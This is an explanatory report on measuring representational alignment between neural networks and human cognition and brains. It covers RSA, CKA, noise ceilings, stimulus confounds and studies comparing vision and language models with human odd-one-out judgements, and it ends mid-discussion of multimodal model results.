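# Measuring representational alignment between neural networks and human cognition

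## What it means for a network to represent things as people do

Representational alignment is the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. The systems can be two people, a person and a monkey, two artificial neural networks, or, as in most of this report, a network and a person. In this literature, a representation is the pattern of activity that a stimulus (a photograph, a word, a sound) produces inside a system, written as a list of numbers. Because the entries in a network's list do not correspond to those in a brain's, researchers compare the two indirectly, by checking whether both systems treat the same things as similar, whether they make the same mistakes, and whether activity in one predicts activity in the other.

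Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, sort the same photographs into piles. Even if their piles match, Ana and Ben may see the photographs differently, because different ways of thinking can produce the same piles. The match may also depend on which photographs they were given, and Ana might make slightly different piles tomorrow. The same difficulties arise when one of the sorters is a neural network.

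Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all work on this problem, largely apart. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, reviewed the three literatures and found three aims running through all of them:

- Measuring alignment means scoring how similar two systems are as they stand. In a well-known case from 2008, neuroscientists showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and to people, recorded from the same part of the visual cortex in each, and found that the two species' patterns of similarity agreed.
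- Bridging means finding a shared space into which both sets of representations fit. Brains differ in shape, so researchers sometimes map several people's scans into the activation space of one network and compare them there. For Ana and Ben, it would mean working out that her "pets" pile is his "indoor animals" pile.
- Increasing alignment means changing one system to make it more like the other, for example by adjusting a vision model until its similarity choices match people's.

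Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that researchers in different disciplines keep redoing one another's work. The same idea goes by "latent space alignment", "concept alignment", "systems alignment" and several other names. Machine-learning researchers who connect an image model to a text model often fit a linear regression from one to the other, which is the method neuroscientists already use to connect two representational spaces. To give the disciplines a common vocabulary, Muttenthaler and colleagues propose describing every study by five components: the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the representations inferred from those measurements, and the function that turns them into a score. Readers can also use the list as a checklist, since a different choice of pictures, brain region or scoring function can change the result even when both systems stay the same.

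AI researchers are interested in representational alignment because they hope that aligned networks will generalise as people do. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) concludes that artificial and biological systems converge on similar representations when their inputs and functions are comparable. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites work linking closer human alignment to learning from fewer examples, coping better with unfamiliar inputs and making more human-like errors. If that is right, a network trained on human text and images might handle new situations roughly as a person would, and a high alignment score looks like evidence that it will.

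### From a photograph to a vector

A digital photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own learned weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero, to produce its activation. A layer of 1,000 units therefore turns a photograph into a list of 1,000 activations. This list is the photograph's representation at that layer, and it can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Repeating this for every photograph gives a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit.

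Language models work on text in much the same way, with a vector for each word or word fragment at every layer. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* describes extracting a vector for every word of a podcast from every hidden layer of two language models, GPT2-XL and Llama-2. Because a network has as many representations of a word as it has layers, researchers have to choose which layer to use. They commonly score every layer and report the best, as *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) does. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether any layer has a brain-like representation, but it gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

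In the table for human data, the columns are small blocks of brain tissue, electrodes, or dimensions inferred from behaviour, rather than network units. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares networks with human brain scans, macaque recordings and human similarity judgements, and gives this mismatch as the reason for comparing patterns of similarity between stimuli instead of individual units.

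### What counts as human data

The most direct behavioural method is to have people rate how alike two things are. The number of pairs to rate grows quickly with the number of objects, and a set of 1,854 objects contains about 1.7 million pairs. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 7.

The odd-one-out task does not use a rating scale. A participant sees three objects and picks the one that least belongs, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million such choices from 12,340 people for 1,854 objects. Covering every possible triplet would have taken 1.06 billion choices, so researchers use a statistical model to infer the full table of similarities from a small sample. The task's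 main weakness is that the third object affects which pair seems most similar. People group a dog with a cat when the third object is a spoon, but may not when it is a wolf.

Classification errors are a third source. People and networks name what is in a picture, and researchers compare which pictures each gets wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues point to evidence that networks without feedback connections may behave like people who see a picture briefly and unlike people who have time to study it, so the human errors in these comparisons depend partly on the exposure time the experimenter chose.

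Brain recordings come closer to the representation itself, but every method involves a trade-off. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation, a slow and indirect consequence of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. It locates activity fairly well but times it poorly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of cortical currents from outside the head with millisecond timing, but gives only a rough location for their source. Some studies collect a lot of data from very few people. Hebart and colleagues scanned three people with fMRI and four with MEG, over twelve sessions each, so that every participant saw thousands of pictures.

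Electrocorticography (ECoG) is precise in both space and time because the electrodes lie directly on the cortex. Surgeons implant them for medical reasons, usually to find where a patient's seizures begin, and they usually stay in for one to two weeks, according to *The Potential of Stereotactic-EEG for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Researchers can therefore record only from the cortex the surgeon needed to cover, and *Electrocorticography of Spatial Shifting and Attentional Selection in Human Superior Parietal Cortex* warns that this tissue may not be functioning normally. The evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* provides recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine participants who listened to one 30-minute story. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the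 brain encoding performance* takes all its results from those nine people. The layer-by-layer study of GPT2-XL and Llama-2 also used nine epilepsy patients and the same podcast, and it had only six electrodes in one of its four brain regions.

### Held-out testing and the noise ceiling

To compare a network with a brain, researchers often find the weighted combination of a layer's activations that best reproduces a voxel's responses, then measure how closely the two match. With thousands of activations and only a few hundred photographs, some combination will fit almost perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore use held-out testing, fitting the weights on some of the photographs and scoring the predictions on the rest.

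Testing on held-out images guards against chance agreement, but it does less to guard against a narrow choice of stimuli. If every dog in the photographs stands on grass and every boat floats on water, Ana can sort by object and Ben by background, and their piles will still match, even on held-out photographs of the same sort. Only a picture that breaks this pattern, such as a dog on a boat, would reveal the difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend testing on whole categories left out of the fitting, and mixing natural images with controlled ones that separate features that usually occur together.

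Interpreting a held-out score requires a noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the best score any model could reach on the data at hand. Even a perfect model would not score 1, because brain recordings are noisy and people differ. If a network's predictions correlate with a voxel's responses at 0.30, and the ceiling for that voxel is a correlation of 0.40, the normalised score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The network then accounts for about 56% of the signal (0.09 / 0.16), not 75%, because explained variance goes with the square of the correlation.

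Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, set out the simplest case, in which one person sees the same stimuli several times and responds in the same way apart from noise:

ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

S is the variance in the response caused by the stimulus, N is the noise variance in a single presentation, and n is the number of presentations averaged together. A ceiling of 0.40 with one presentation implies that N is about five times S. Averaging twelve presentations raises the ceiling to about 0.83 and the network's raw score from 0.30 to about 0.63. The argument for normalising is that the raw score rises even though the network has not changed.

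In practice, ceilings can be very low. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) estimated the ceiling by predicting one listener's fMRI responses from those of other listeners, and found an average of 0.117 across all voxels. A raw correlation of 0.06 would then be about half of what is achievable. Dividing by such a small number makes the normalised score very sensitive to errors in estimating the ceiling, which are common.

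One error is to treat split-half reliability, the correlation between averages of two halves of the repeated trials, as the limit on the correlation a model can reach. Van Bree and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, show that it is instead the limit on the variance a model can explain, and that most papers they examined made this error. The limit on correlation is its square root. If the 0.40 in the example were a split-half reliability, the true ceiling would be about 0.63 and the network's normalised score 0.47. Maier and colleagues find that when the repeated trials come from different people, whose brains express the same response differently, the usual estimators set the ceiling too low and the normalised score comes out too high. They recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised one, which here would be 0.30 to 0.75. That wide range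 seems to represent fairly how much can be learned from a single brain score.

A model that reaches the noise ceiling is not necessarily correct. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) points out that the data so far have only failed to reject such a model, and that more data might still reveal its flaws.

Behavioural data also have ceilings, because people disagree with one another. In the odd-one-out task, where guessing gives 33%, Hebart and colleagues put the ceiling at about 68%. When one person saw the same triplet again soon afterwards, they gave the same answer about 86% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects stable differences between people. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports 56% to 57% for models that handle both images and text, after training designed to bring them closer to human judgements. That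 is about two thirds of the way from chance to the ceiling.

### Four different claims

"The network is like us" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

*The two systems behave alike.* Ana and Ben sort the photographs into the same piles, but as the example of the dogs on grass shows, they may be attending to quite different things. It is safer to draw conclusions when their piles differ. If they sort the same photographs differently, then either their representations differ or they use those representations differently when sorting.

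Ana and Ben have similar representations if both think of dogs as similar to wolves and unlike boats. They could still sort animals into different piles, if Ana goes by how dangerous an animal is and Ben by whether it lives indoors. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar outputs, though they expect representations and outputs to influence each other during learning.

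A network might also represent things as people do in the sense that it computes in the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben each sort the same photographs by date. Ana swaps neighbouring pictures until none is out of place. Ben picks one picture, divides the rest into earlier and later, and repeats the process on each group. They finish with the same sequence, but Ana has used bubblesort and Ben quicksort. Muttenthaler and colleagues use these two algorithms to illustrate how little an output reveals about the process behind it. Similarity scores do not establish that two systems compute in the same way either. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026), which reports shared structure across models of three different kinds, cautions that its geometric measures do not test whether the representations serve the same function. A system can also rely equally on two signals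 when one of them barely changes its activations, and most distance measures will then miss that signal almost entirely.

*They pursue the same goals.* Ana is making a family album and Ben is choosing pictures to sell. They could make the same piles, judge similarity the same way and follow the same sorting procedure, and their different goals would show only in what each did next. A goal here is what a system's choices tend to bring about across situations. Value alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what people intend or value, is a claim about goals, so it is largely separate from representational alignment despite the shared word.

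A model that does more of what people want can even resemble them less. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses "aligned" in yet another sense, to describe a language model that has been trained further after learning to predict text, typically towards responses that people prefer. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Suh and colleagues that, when given no examples, such models are much worse at predicting people's opinions than the same models before the further training.

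## Comparing the geometry of two systems

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman suggested comparing the relations between representations rather than the representations themselves. The brain activity that represents a square is not square, and it may differ greatly between two people. But if both people represent squares as closer to rectangles than to circles, and agree in the same way about other shapes, then the similarities among their representations match. Shepard and Chipman called this correspondence between two sets of similarities a second-order isomorphism.

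Neuroscientists later used the idea to compare brains they could not otherwise align. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) compared recordings from single neurons in monkeys with fMRI scans of people. They point out that nobody can match even two monkeys neuron for neuron, because individuals have different numbers of neurons. Their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares each response only with other responses in the same brain.

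### How RSA works

1. Show the same stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each system, calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. A common choice is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two patterns across neurons, voxels or units. The results fill a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with a row and a column for each stimulus and zeros down the diagonal.
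3. Correlate the two matrices, using each pair of stimuli once and leaving out the diagonal.
4. Shuffle the stimulus labels on one matrix many times, and count how often the shuffled matrix does as well as the real one.

Suppose the stimuli are photographs of a dog, a cat, a car and a truck, which make six pairs.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Model dissimilarity | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
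| dog-cat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| car-truck | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cat-car | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| dog-car | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| dog-truck | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| cat-truck | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks, which makes it suitable for comparing brain scans with network activations, whose numbers are on unrelated scales. Every pair's two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences (d²) add up to 6. With m pairs, the formula is:

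ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83

Even a correlation this high would occur with random labels about 8% of the time, because two of the 24 ways to label four stimuli do at least this well. Swapping "dog" and "cat" in the model's matrix, for example, raises the correlation to 0.94. Researchers shuffle the labels rather than the six numbers because each photograph appears in three pairs, so the numbers are not independent.

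With fMRI, errors can enter before anyone calculates a correlation. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed that the usual way of estimating activity patterns from a scan adds spurious structure to the similarity matrix. Brain activity at one moment is correlated with activity shortly afterwards, so the estimated patterns for two stimuli can look alike because of when the experimenter showed them.

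### What the monkeys and people had in common

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 92 photographs of isolated objects, which make 4,186 pairs. The monkey data came from 674 neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two animals. IT cortex is a late stage of visual processing, important for recognising objects. The human data came from 316 voxels in the IT cortex of each of four people. The two species' dissimilarities correlated at 0.49, higher than in any of 10,000 random relabellings.

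In both matrices, animate things were far from inanimate ones, and faces and bodies formed separate groups among the animate things. The matrices also agreed on differences within categories, though unevenly, with a correlation of 0.51 among animate objects but only 0.20 among inanimate ones. Among human faces it was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, although twelve faces gave only 66 pairs to compare. The species agreed least on the pictures of an aubergine and the back of a person's head, which were also the only two that the human participants had described as ambiguous.

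The match does not seem to come from simple visual features. In human IT cortex, pairs that crossed the animate-inanimate boundary were 36 percentile points more dissimilar than pairs that did not, compared with at most 7 points in early visual cortex. Models based on colour, silhouettes or a simulation of early visual processing did not reproduce the categories either. Mur, Meys and colleagues later found that people tend to judge objects as similar when those objects evoke similar patterns in human IT cortex (*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, 2013).

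### Which differences a measure ignores

Machine-learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019. Let X be a table of one system's activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and let Y be the table for the other system. After subtracting each column's mean:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

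Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Up to a constant factor, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. An equivalent calculation takes the dot product of the responses to every pair of stimuli within each system and measures how closely the two resulting tables agree. CKA is therefore also a second-order comparison.

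RSA, CKA and linear regression can give very different results for the same two systems. Suppose people and a network both represent a mouse, an elephant, a skateboard and a truck with two numbers, one for whether the thing is alive and one for whether it is large. In people, the "alive" number is 0 or 3 and the "large" number is 0 or 1. In the network, "alive" is 0 or 1 and "large" is 0 or 3.

Regression scores 1 because it can reproduce the human numbers perfectly by tripling one of the network's numbers and dividing the other by three. RSA, with straight-line (Euclidean) distances and a Spearman correlation, gives 0.50, because the mouse is nearest the elephant in the human data but nearest the skateboard in the network's. Linear CKA gives 18/82, or 0.22. The scores differ because regression ignores the relative weight of the two features, while RSA and CKA treat it as part of the representation.

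The table shows which transformations of one system's activations leave each score the same. "Changes" means that the score generally changes. The last column assumes a regression from those activations with no penalty on large weights.

| Change to the activations | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, 1 − r | Linear CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the whole space | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
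| Multiplying everything by one number | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding the same pattern to every stimulus | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Any invertible linear map, such as stretching one direction | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |

Choosing a measure means deciding in advance which differences between the systems matter. A measure that ignores rotation cannot show whether individual units play the same roles in both, because rotation mixes the units. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the distances between response patterns still capture what information any linear decoder could read out. Regression is much more permissive because it ignores differences that any linear map could remove, so it depends heavily on held-out testing.

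CKA has a separate problem when there are few stimuli and many units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that independent random data can drive the standard CKA score to its maximum. This happens because long random patterns are all about equally far apart, so each stimulus's similarity to itself dominates both similarity tables. For n stimuli and p units in each system, random data score roughly p/(p + n), which is 0.91 for 100 stimuli and 1,000 units. Shuffling real brain data so that responses no longer matched their stimuli also barely changed the standard score. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this. Without that correction, a CKA of 0.9 from a study with few images is very weak evidence of alignment.

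### When shape and texture go together

Suppose people compare the dog, cat, car and truck by shape, but a network registers only texture. The network detects fur on the dog and cat and metal on the car and truck, so it gives dog-cat and car-truck a dissimilarity of 1 and the other four pairs 2. Its correlation with the human matrix is 0.83, the same as for the model in the worked example, even though the network does not use shape. Texture here is a second-order confound, a feature whose pattern of similarities across the stimuli mimics that of another feature.

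In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) investigated whether this could happen with real networks and brains. An earlier version, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, describes the puzzle that prompted the work. Many studies had found that networks trained on standard photographs rely on shortcuts such as texture, while people rely mainly on shape. Yet the same networks had high RSA scores against human and monkey IT cortex.

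Their first simulation used two clusters of 50 points on a plane. Similarity depended on the distance between two points in one artificial system, and on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other. With clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), points that were far apart also lay in different directions, and the two systems' matrices were highly correlated. With clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie in the same direction, the correlation was low, although neither system had changed.

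Dujmović and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs in ten categories, and trained further copies on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position gave away the category. These copies classified almost perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects. The researchers had chosen the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.90 with the original classifier's dissimilarities between categories. When the images contained the pixel, the RSA score between the original classifier and these copies came close to the noise ceiling. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to those dissimilarities.

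The next comparison was with monkey IT cortex, using 3,200 images in eight categories and a 5 × 5 pixel patch. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkey data about as well as normally trained networks did. A supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.38), though this does not prove the scores were equal. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers used the monkey data to place the patches, and the monkeys had seen the images without patches.

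The final simulation is more worrying because Dujmović and colleagues did not need brain data to place the pixels. They put the pixels for animate categories near one another, and those for faces closer together than those for bodies. They then compared the resulting networks with human responses to the 92 pictures from the 2008 study. Again, the scores did not differ significantly from those of normal networks (p = 0.65), and placing the pixels at random lowered them. Many sets of photographs have nested categories like these. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles a ship, in colour and texture as well as in shape, so a network could use any of these features and still produce a similar matrix. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such a confound explains any published result.

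Philosophers had raised a similar objection in the 1990s. As the supplement recounts, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore imagined one person who represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another who represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog occupies the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it differently. One possible answer is that a representation consists only of its similarities to other representations, in which case two systems with the same geometry represent things in the same way by definition. Even then, a single RSA score would not establish that two systems represent things in the same way, because their geometries can match for one set of stimuli and differ for another, as the two clusters of points showed.

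Better-chosen stimuli can separate shape from texture. For example, the cat could be given a metal surface and the car covered in fur. If people still go by shape, the human matrix stays the same, but the texture network now pairs the dog with the car and the cat with the truck. Its correlation with the human matrix falls from 0.83 to −0.62. Dujmović and colleagues recommend such controlled experiments. In a later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they conclude that researchers using RSA to compare networks with people will need to manipulate images to remove the confounds.

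This seems like a good reply when researchers already suspect a particular feature. It helps less with features that nobody has thought of, and photographs contain many of these. Dujmović and colleagues also suggest using "controversial stimuli", which Golan and colleagues designed in 2020 by searching for images on which different models make conflicting predictions. Researchers don't have to name the feature to use this method, but it can only distinguish between existing models.

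Confounds also affect methods other than RSA. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on monkey data to find which visual features allow networks to predict IT activity. They concluded that prediction accuracy is not a good measure of alignment either.

### Choosing between measures

Even with the same stimuli, the choice of measure can change which model ranks highest. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites two 2024 studies in which different alignment measures ranked models inconsistently, and notes that researchers often give no explicit reason for the measure they use. Variants of RSA can also give different results. Dujmović and colleagues cite Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' comparison of distance measures, where the choice of measure significantly affected the results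 and the best one differed between studies.

Nobody knows the true similarity between a network and a brain, so researchers have to judge similarity measures by some other standard. Yiqing Bo and colleagues used behaviour in work presented at the 2025 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, in the session *Representational Alignment*. They tested eight measures on vision networks, checking whether networks that scored as similar on a measure also behaved similarly across a range of tasks and datasets. The best were linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining gap. Both also separated trained from untrained networks well. Linear predictivity, the regression approach common in neuroscience, tracked behaviour only moderately.

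As the example of the mouse and the elephant suggests, a network that gives more weight to size than to whether something is alive will probably group new things differently from one that does the opposite. Regression does not capture that difference. Because it is so flexible, it may also favour the wrong model, as *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found in model recovery tests.

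Which measure is best can depend on the standard used to judge it. Bo and colleagues judged measures by how well they predict the behaviour of networks. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues instead judged them by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex, and found that first-order measures, which compare response patterns directly, were the most consistent across individuals.

In the same CCN session, Imran Thobani and colleagues suggest using the variation between animals to decide which transformations to allow. They look for the strictest set that can still map one animal's responses in a brain area onto another's, and then allow a model only those transformations. On this view, a difference between a network and a brain matters if it is larger than the differences between two brains. They tested the idea on simulated networks, mice and people, and in each case the transformations predicted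 responses accurately while still distinguishing different brain areas.

A measure can also fail by giving nearly every model the same score. When *Only Brains Align with Brains* applied a standard procedure to brain scans of people watching videos, a wide range of vision models appeared equally aligned with the brain. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which a model counts as aligned with a brain region only if it is also as similar to each of the other regions as that region is.

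## Whether networks and people share concepts

A network and a person can have similar dissimilarity matrices for different reasons, as the texture example showed, and they might also draw different conclusions about the next dog they meet. "They share the concept of a dog" can therefore be a weaker or a stronger claim:

- *The same groupings.* Ana and Ben both put dogs with wolves and away from boats.
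- *The same dimensions.* They also group things by the same properties. If Ana goes by whether a thing is alive and Ben by whether it has fur, their piles will often match even though their dimensions differ.
- *The same use in inference.* They reason with the concept in the same way. When they hear that dogs can carry a certain parasite, both suspect that wolves can carry it too.

Similarity judgements test groupings directly, but they reveal dimensions only under an extra assumption. Researchers usually fit a statistical model that gives each object a list of numbers, one per dimension. To get a similarity score for two objects, the model multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products (the dot product). Rotating all the lists together leaves every score unchanged, so two blends of "alive" and "large" could replace those two dimensions without changing any predicted choice.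 To settle on one version, researchers require that no number be negative and that most be zero, on the assumption that a real object has only a few notable properties. People can easily name most of the resulting dimensions, which is some evidence that the assumption is sensible.

Similarity judgements do not test inference. A person may group whales with sharks because of their shape and still conclude, when asked, that a whale has to come up for air.

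### How a network picks the odd one out

Most of the evidence comes from THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 concrete, nameable objects that Hebart and colleagues used to collect people's odd-one-out choices. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a 66-dimension model fitted to those choices, with dimensions such as "red", "round" and "animal-related". It also notes that the original model is limited by using only one photograph per object. If the apple in the picture was red, the model represents apples in general as red.

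An image classifier cannot take instructions, so researchers work out its answer from its activations. They show it the three photographs, record a vector for each, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The pair with the highest similarity belongs together, and the remaining photograph is the network's odd one out. Here is an example with only two units:

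| Photograph | "Animal" unit | "Green" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 1 | 2 |
| Cat on a sofa | 1 | 0 |
| Car on a lawn | 0 | 2 |

The dog and the car have a similarity of 0.89, the dog and the cat 0.45, and the cat and the car 0. The network's odd one out is therefore the cat, whereas most people would presumably pick the car. The network's score is the percentage of triplets on which its answer matches a person's.

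### What made vision models agree with people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, ran this test on dozens of vision models, using an earlier release of THINGS with 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people. Guessing scores 33%, and because participants disagree with each other, the highest possible score on this release is about 67%.

Many of the models were classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Others were self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabelled photographs, for instance by recognising that two altered copies came from the same picture. A third group, including OpenAI's CLIP, learned to match photographs with their captions. The researchers also tested a very large classifier trained on about three billion images.

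More accurate classifiers were hardly more human-like. Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was 0.10. AlexNet, an early network that classified 57% of ImageNet pictures correctly, matched 50.5% of human choices, while NASNet-L, which classified 81% correctly, matched 51.7%. The number of parameters made no visible difference either.

The training objective, the formula a network learns to optimise, mattered much more. One architecture, ResNet-50, matched 46% of human choices with one classification objective and 53% with another. Self-supervised networks with that architecture matched 47% to 48% when they learned to represent copies of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently. Three that learned only to represent copies similarly matched fewer choices, about 42% for the two best known, although they did better on ImageNet.

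The effect of training data became clear only after Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human choices to learn a linear transformation of each network's activations. They tested the transformation on triplets made up entirely of objects that had not been used to learn it. In the example above, dividing the "green" number by four would make the dog and the cat the closest pair, and the network would now pick the car. One version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, rose from 46.7% to 60.6%, about four fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling, while AlexNet rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%. This version of CLIP had therefore looked less human-like than AlexNet, a far weaker network, until the transformation was applied.

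The transformation also improved agreement with two other sets of human data, for which 20 people each had arranged 118 or 144 pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses a similar transformation as a step towards bringing networks closer to human judgements.

A score of 60% after the transformation seems to be good evidence that CLIP's activations contain most of the information people use to judge similarity. It does not show that CLIP weights each kind of information as people do, because the researchers took those weights from people.

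All the caption-trained models and the three-billion-image classifier scored between 60% and 61.5%, even though the caption datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to close the gap, but they were judging the vision models of 2022. Most of these models also came pretrained from different laboratories and differed in several ways at once, although the ResNet-50 comparisons held the other settings fixed.

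Agreement also varied widely between concepts. The researchers fitted a 45-dimension statistical model to the human choices and kept only the triplets it predicted correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then sorted these triplets by the dimension that best explained why two of the objects went together. The networks represented food and animals well. They did badly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, especially if trained only on ImageNet. The caption-trained models and the three-billion-image classifier were much better on sports.

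In general, the dimensions that mattered most to people were the easiest to recover from the activations. It may also matter that a crown and a throne look nothing alike. Training a network to tell kinds of objects apart does little to group the two together, while captions sometimes mention both in the same sentence. But captions did not help with everything, and on vehicles the caption-trained models were among the worst before the transformation.

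### The same choice for different reasons

These scores do not show whether a network groups things by the properties people use. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) investigated this by treating a network as a participant. They chose VGG-16, an image classifier from the mid-2010s that neuroscientists often use as a model of vision. They used its activations to derive answers to 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, then fitted the same kind of statistical model to these answers and to 4.7 million human ones.

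The analysis produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, and many looked alike. For example, both sets included dimensions for food and for roundness. The similarity matrices of the two systems correlated at 0.55.

Two raters then labelled every dimension as visual, semantic (to do with what a thing is or is for), a mixture of the two, or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. The dimensions from the network and from four other networks were more often visual or mixed, though the difference was smaller for CLIP. The raters worked in the same laboratory and agreed on these labels only 82% of the time, but an analysis using a language model's text representations showed a similar pattern.

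Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. Correlations between the best-matched pairs reached 0.80 and declined steadily across the others. Both people and the network had a dimension for animals. The human dimension was high for animals in general, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, possibly because animals are often photographed behind mesh. Mahner and colleagues had already examined the network's dimensions with standard tools, such as heat maps of the image regions that drive a dimension and artificial images generated to maximise it. In those tests, the dimensions had looked coherent and much like human ones. The researchers found the mismatch only when they looked for images on which the network and people disagreed.

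To see whether this affected behaviour, they removed one dimension at a time from each statistical model and measured how the predicted choice changed. For a sizeable fraction of triplets, the network and people made the same choice because of different dimensions. In the same way, Ana and Ben made the same piles even though Ana sorted by what the things were and Ben by how they looked.

This is probably the clearest evidence that networks and people can form matching groupings without using the same dimensions, though it has limits. The bias towards visual properties is relative, and the gains from the linear transformation in the 2022 study suggest that networks often contain semantic information but give it little weight. Mahner and colleagues also note that people may rely more on visual properties when they recognise an object than when they judge similarity. If so, the comparison may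 exaggerate the difference between people and a network trained for recognition.

### Asking language models directly

A language model can take instructions, so researchers can ask it which item is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the 4.7 million triplets that people had judged to two models, both since replaced. GPT-3.5 received a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. They fitted a statistical model to each set of answers and kept 66 dimensions to match the number found for people.

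The groupings were similar to people's. A simple classifier used the dimensions to sort 1,112 objects into 18 broad categories, with an accuracy of 83% for GPT-3.5, 78% for Gemini and 87% for people, compared with about 10% by chance. Language carries much of this structure, so even a model that had only read descriptions could do well. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements from vision and from language converge, and that models built on language models accounted for those judgements best.

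The dimensions matched less well. Out of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. That threshold is lenient, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Both models tended to make finer distinctions than people. For example, GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock.

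Neither model had counterparts to the human dimensions for "red" and "black". This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, because a description of an object gives little information about the colours in one photograph of it. The result is more informative for Gemini, which was given the same pictures as the people. Gemini did have dimensions for roundness, graininess and crowding, so it was using some visual information.

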